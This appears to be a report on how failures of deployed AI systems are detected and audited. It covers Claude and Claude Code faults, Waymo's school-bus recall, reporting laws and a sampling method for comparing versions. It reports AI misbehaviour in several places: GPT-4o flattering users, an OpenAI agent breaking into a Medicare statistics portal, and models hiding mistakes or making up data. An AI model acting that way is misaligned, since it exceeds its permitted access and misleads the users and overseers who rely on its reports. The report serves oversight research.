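To support the substitution claim, researchers would have to show that AI systems share more errors than the people they replace. Few studies measure both on the same task. Kohli's is one, because the data set includes labels from 100 people for every item:

| Set of items | Nine AI judges are worth | Figure for people |
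|---|---|---|
| First set, where the group scored 72.0% | 2.18 | 5.79 |
| Second set, same task with other sentences | 2.35 | 4.78 |
| Third set, choosing the likelier of two explanations | 2.48 | 4.03 |

Adding more AI judges would not close the gap. At an average correlation of 0.39, any number of AI judges would be equivalent to at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes on the first set, and the limits on the other two sets are also below the human figures. Kohli also tested whether shared difficulty explained the similarity, sorting the items by how much people disagreed about them to avoid estimating difficulty from the models' own answers. Difficulty accounted for at most a third of the difference between the group's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. This does not fully answer Jo and colleagues, because a sentence can be hard for language models without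 being hard for people.

The comparison also favours people, because the "right" answer to each item is whatever most of the 100 people chose. If 80 of them shared a misconception, the study would count their answer as correct and the other 20 people as wrong. The study cannot detect the most widely shared human mistakes, so it probably makes people look more independent than they are.

The two programming experiments can be roughly compared because the students and the AI tools worked from the same specification. The students' programs failed together about ten times as often as independence predicts, and the AI programs 3.7 times as often. These ratios suggest that the students were more alike, but a few bad programs can greatly lower a ratio by raising the number of shared failures expected by chance. Among the 13 AI programs written in Pascal, the language all the students used, the ratio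 was 155. In addition, no more than eight student programs failed on any one test, while 16 AI programs failed on identical inputs. The experiments therefore do not settle which group's failures were more correlated, but they show that the failures of people working separately are far from independent.

Spiro cites earlier research that put the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, far below the 0.77 for the three AI models. The human forecasters did not answer the same 568 questions as the models, so the questions may explain part of the difference.

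Spiro also looked for signs that AI errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the forecasts of a large online community later moved towards the AI models' answers. They also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no clear effect of AI. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the forecasters were skilled, so they had less need to rely on a chatbot.

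Even before ChatGPT, the community's errors across five subjects, such as technology and health, correlated with the models' errors at 0.87. With only five subjects this could be chance, but it would be expected if the models had learned human biases from human writing. If so, a person who checks an AI system may share some of its blind spots, though probably fewer than another AI system would.

Studies of this kind mostly compare systems or people that look at the same case, but the substitution claim also depends on what happens across organisations. Two radiologists at one hospital may overlook the same kind of tumour because they trained together, but radiologists elsewhere may have learned to spot it. If every hospital uses the same software, its blind spot affects them all. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation covers many firms, but it compares AI models with random rankings, not with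 human recruiters, who may also reject the same applicants for the same reasons.

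## Whether failures of deployed AI systems are detected later

When many people depend on the same AI system, a fault in it keeps doing harm until somebody finds and repairs it. Several companies have published dated accounts of such faults. The accounts cover only faults that somebody noticed, and most come from the company responsible, but they give enough detail to show which stages of detection were slow.

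### Three bugs behind one set of complaints

In August 2025, users of Claude, a family of AI models from Anthropic, began reporting worse or inconsistent answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models, not in the models themselves. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another, a configuration mistake, corrupted some of the output. The third was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the system also selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

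The routing bug lasted longest, from 5 August to 4 September, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of notices to customers. At first it affected a small percentage of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, but it spread from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to that model. Anthropic opened a formal incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the bug began.

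Users had noticed the problem by then, and their reports had reached the company, but working out what the reports meant was slow. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip, and each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on each, so the complaints did not indicate a single cause.

Willison's blog post about the company's postmortem, *Anthropic* (2025), quotes two further reasons for the delay. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A test that marks only the final answer would record no change if the model made a mistake and then corrected it. The company's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the answers people were complaining about.

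Enguehard and Lehn described a similar conflict in voting, where the log that would reveal a fault would also reveal how people voted. The conflict is milder for chatbots, because a user can choose to submit a bad conversation, whereas a voter who could share a record of her ballot could also sell her vote.

Some of the delay may have a simpler explanation. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks on individual parts of a program. The test that Anthropic published for the compiler bug only printed the output, so a person had to judge whether it was correct. If Hearn was right, ordinary software testing might have caught at least one of the bugs before any user saw it.

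### Three product changes that looked like normal variation

Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations, but a similar problem occurred the following spring. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traces complaints about its programming assistant, Claude Code, to three changes it had made on purpose.

On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model reasons before answering. Long reasoning had sometimes made the program look frozen, and internal tests suggested that the lower setting was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company restored the old one. Anthropic knew about the change and had announced it, and the delay came from deciding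 whether the users were right.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save money and time, but it did so again at every later step. Claude continued to work but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive.

People and automated tools had reviewed the code, it had passed several kinds of test, and Anthropic's staff were using the product. But the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

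In the third change, on 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

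Each change affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic had started investigating in early March, but found the complaints hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback. It credits the fixes to users who sent reports through the product or posted reproducible examples.

Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code from the second change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging for automated review, but the test covered only one bug, and the engineers who set it up already knew the bug was there.

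### An update that users liked

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 failed differently, because the test users approved of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

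Five days is fast, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so many of them could have received the new answers in that time.

OpenAI had taken many of the precautions a careful company would take. Its usual evaluations looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of users who kept the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it.

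People often like being agreed with, so an approval rating is a poor way to detect flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the update. The A/B test therefore measured something close to what the training had rewarded. In Rivest's terms, the test had a separate group of voters but no separate record, because the model and the test both depended on the same kind of approval.

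Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no evaluation for sycophancy that could confirm their impression, and it decided to go ahead because its metrics were positive. It now calls this the wrong decision and says that it will let such judgements block a release even when the metrics look good. The testers had completed the first two stages of detection, noticing the problem and telling the people in charge, but they could not prove it.

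### One agent and 22 silent failures

Large companies have millions of users who may complain about failures, but an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools and little supervision, may have only one user. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal assistant that Wu owns and runs, which performs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends summaries to Wu's phone. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automatic indicator showed it as healthy. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

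In one of them, damaged text caused a request to fail, and the error messages were saved among the notes that a language model used to write a daily summary. The model treated the messages as news and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible", because the system turns its own error into a normal-looking answer. Older software would more likely have sent an error message or nothing at all.

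The 60-day failure was in backups to an external disk, which kept failing because the computer's operating system had denied permission. It also denied permission to the tools Wu used to find the cause, and these returned empty results, which looked as if nothing was wrong. Wu ruled out six explanations before finding the right one in the operating system's log.

People found about 70% of the incidents by reading the system's output and thinking it looked wrong, although the system had 4,286 automatic tests and 827 other checks. Wu eventually set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would, and reports that this continued to find more than the automatic checks did.

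These figures cover a single system with an unusually attentive owner, and Wu describes the shares as qualitative. Wu and Claude, which helped to build the system and draft the paper, classified the incidents. More importantly, the study includes an incident only if the automatic indicators missed it, so tests were almost certain to account for few of the discoveries. Wu also found that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of the first 15 incidents in advance, but the selection rule made that almost certain too. The tests may have stopped hundreds of other faults that never became incidents.

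Comparing the remaining ways of finding a fault is more useful. When the tests missed a fault, a reader usually found it. The study does not include failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the longest delay may be more than the 60 days recorded.

Wu also tested the checks by deliberately breaking the system to see whether an alarm went off. When one alarm failed to go off, this led to the discovery that 67 checks had been running empty pieces of code for months and passing every time.

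Some evidence suggests that the problem is not limited to Wu's assistant. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks on security tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the work passed the tests but was not secure. Because these were test tasks, the results do not show how long similar failures would last in use.

### Cameras that belonged to somebody else

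A fault in driverless taxis left better evidence because school buses had cameras. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, and wait until the lights go off and the sign folds back. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes how Waymo's taxis stopped for school buses and then set off too early.

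Waymo had designed its software to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025, it widely deployed a new release that changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. A car that had stopped for a bus could now drive on because the software determined that the car was in the way. All 3,067 driverless vehicles with the software had the fault.

Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers looked into a rise in such cases and found the cause. The regulator opened an investigation on 17 October, after a Waymo car in Atlanta passed a bus. Waymo rolled out the repair to its whole fleet between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It reported 12 traffic citations connected to the fault and no collisions.

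FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports that the Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its own footage, where it found 20 illegal passes since August. The cameras had recorded the fault, but like ballots in a sealed box, the recordings could prove it only if someone had a reason to check them.

The footage mattered more after the repair, because Waymo had fixed the cause it had found, but the cameras recorded every illegal pass, whatever the cause. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, and that it refused to suspend service in school districts. But the district continued to record violations. By late January it had documented 23 (Education Week, 2026), and a second federal agency, the National Transportation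 Safety Board (NTSB), had opened an investigation.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of the later cases, which involved a human check. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

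Those five vehicles suggest a way to test Waymo's claim about human drivers. The cameras record both human drivers and Waymo's cars, so an investigator could compare how often each passes a stopped bus. The comparison would also require a count of how often each met a stopped bus and stopped properly, which a camera that photographs only offenders would not provide.

### Where the time went

| Fault | Reached users | First known sign | Fixed | Time to fix |
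|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flattery | 24 April 2025 | Expert testers, before release | About 29 April | 5 days |
| Claude routing bug | 5 August 2025 | Users, in August | 4 September | 30 days |
| Waymo and school buses | Mid-September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring, 22 September | 17 November | About 9 weeks |
| Claude Code effort setting | 4 March 2026 | Users, soon after | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code deleting its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Users | 10 April | 15 days |
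| Claude Code length limit | 16 April 2026 | A broader evaluation | 20 April | 4 days |

In most of these cases, somebody noticed a problem quickly. The companies then took days or weeks to decide whether the reports were real, find the cause and act. Anthropic needed a way to tell which complaints had a common cause. It already had plenty of complaints, and more would not necessarily have helped.

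The table does not show that AI faults take longer to detect than the human mistakes they replace, because none of these cases has a human process running alongside it for comparison. It also over-represents faults that are easy to notice. Programmers notice when an assistant keeps forgetting what it is doing, but Potts and Sudhof found that most failed chatbot conversations contain no complaint, so a fault that caused only failures like these might be missing from the table.

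### When a reporting duty starts

Some governments now require companies to report serious AI failures. These laws could speed up the second stage of detection, when news of a failure reaches somebody who can act on it, but they do much less for the first stage.

California's law on the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models, SB 53, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days "of discovering" it, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the code. An analysis written for the California Legislature says the bill also sets a 24-hour limit for imminent threats. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its limit is 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

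According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to have a reasonable belief that one has. The second condition stops a company from delaying its report by never reaching a conclusion. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

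In every case, the reporting deadline depends on somebody noticing the failure, so a company that monitors its systems badly may go for months without having to report it.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs, from government emails, a breach in Australia that shows how long the gap can be. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

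| Step | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it went back over records of billions of agent runs. Its email about the breach then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email was sent. When the government announced the breach later that month, SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted the prime minister as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

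If a rule like New York's had covered this breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August, 26 days before it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that. It is also doubtful that a breach with no known victims would count as critical. California's law, for instance, defines catastrophic risk as starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The laws also require little information about detection itself. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what New York's reporting system must collect: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The list does not include the date someone noticed the incident. Wu argues that every incident report should include how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. With those two facts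 from every developer, a regulator could calculate the delays that researchers now piece together from blog posts and emails tabled in parliament.

Much of what regulators learn may also remain unpublished. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the public may be unable to see them. The state must still publish an annual report on incidents, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

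Companies sometimes disclose failures when no law requires them to. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published six cases in which its models hid mistakes or made up data, and that it set out how it would report such cases in future. Voluntary reports are valuable, but a company can disclose only the concealment it has detected.

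Public databases record failures later still. The AI Incident Database describes a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that gathers its cases automatically from news sources. A failure has to become news before the monitor can include it. The AI Incident Database itself lists the Medicare breach as incident 1707 and dates it to June, when hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known about it, so a researcher who counted incidents by month would not see the delay.

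Reporting systems also suit failures that are recognisable events, such as a hospital's infusion pump that stops working. If software that reads scans starts to miss slightly more tumours after an update, each miss looks like one a radiologist might also have made, so nobody has an event to report. The increase becomes visible only when somebody adds up the cases, as with the Horizon shortfalls.

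### Checking a new version against the old one

A company that wants to find such faults sooner can borrow from election audits and have people check random cases against evidence that the AI system did not produce. It can also release a new version to a few users first and leave a comparison group on the old one. After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic promised gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable, along with "soak periods", in which a change must run for a while before wider release.

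Detecting a new failure in an AI system requires checking whether the new version makes more mistakes than the previous one. The audit formula for finding at least one wrong case is not enough for this, because AI systems make some mistakes even when nothing new has gone wrong.

Suppose an energy supplier's AI assistant answers 100,000 questions about bills each week, and 2% of its answers are wrong. An update would raise this to 4%, but nobody knows that yet. The supplier gives the update to a random 10% of customers for a week. Staff then draw random questions from both groups, work out the right answers from the customers' accounts, and only afterwards look at the assistant's answers, without knowing which version gave each one.

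If p is the old error rate and q is the new one, the number of answers that staff must check from each version is about:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

With this constant, the supplier has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good.

| Error rate after the update | Answers to check from each version | Staff time at 5 minutes an answer |
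|---|---|---|
| 10% | 135 | 22 hours |
| 4% | 1,140 | 190 hours |
| 2.5% | 13,800 | 2,300 hours |

Finding the rise to 4% would take about five weeks of one person's paid work. The update would cause about 200 extra wrong answers during the trial week. It would have caused about 8,600 if the supplier had released it to everybody and taken 30 days to fix it, as Anthropic did with the routing bug. A rise to 2.5% is much harder to find, because the supplier would need 13,800 answers from the new version, more than it would give in a week.

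The comparison group also deals with the problem Anthropic had in spring 2026. If complaints rise equally in both groups, the cause is probably something other than the update, such as a change in what people ask. If several changes overlap, the company needs at least one group that receives none of them.

Faults that affect only some users are harder to detect. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. If 5% of the supplier's conversations were like that, and the update doubled the error rate in those alone, the overall rate would rise from 2% to 2.1%. Staff would have to check about 315,000 answers from each version to have the same chance of finding the fault. If they sampled only idle sessions, they would need just 1,140 from each version, but somebody would first have to suspect that those sessions were affected.

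### Records and outcomes

Once staff find a difference, they can trace its cause only if the supplier has kept each answer with the question and the model's version, instructions and settings. The Claude Code problems came from a setting, a piece of surrounding code and a line of instructions, so a log that named only the model would not have helped much. OpenAI also relied on old records to discover the Medicare breach, since nobody had raised the alarm in June.

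Keeping everything would create the privacy problem that slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025. As a compromise, the supplier could ask a random group of users in advance for permission to keep their conversations, so that engineers have some complete ones to study when complaints arrive. People who agree may use the system differently from those who refuse, so the supplier should still look at complaints from everybody else.

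Outcomes can reveal errors that the sample missed. A customer who was told the wrong amount will eventually receive a bill for a different one, and may call again or complain to an ombudsman. The supplier could compare how often customers in the two groups call again or complain. These signals arrive late, but they cover every customer and cost little to collect. They are especially useful if someone outside the company holds them, as the Austin school district held its footage, because the company then cannot decide to stop looking.

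### Tasks without an agreed right answer

Errors are easier to measure for the energy supplier than for many users of AI, because a bill has a right answer. Even small disagreements about what is right make the comparison much harder. Suppose that staff misjudge 10% of the answers they check, marking some good ones as wrong and some wrong ones as good. The old version's apparent error rate would then be 11.6% and the new one's 13.2%. The true gap of two percentage points would shrink to 1.6 and be much noisier, so staff would need to check about 6,650 answers from each version, nearly six times as many as before. Using AI judges would reduce the cost, but they may make the same mistakes as the assistant.

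For some tasks, more careful checking would not help. Experts can disagree about whether a letter of condolence is well written, or whether somebody should leave a job, without any of them having made a mistake. In such cases, a comparison can show only which version the reviewers prefer. OpenAI ran such a comparison in April 2025 and then had to withdraw the preferred version.

A company can still check the parts of such an answer that can be right or wrong. Reviewers may disagree about career advice, but they can find out whether the salary figures are real, whether the assistant left out something the user had said about her health, and whether it gives the opposite advice when she describes the same job with more enthusiasm. The last check would have tested directly for flattery, without requiring reviewers to agree on whether she should resign.
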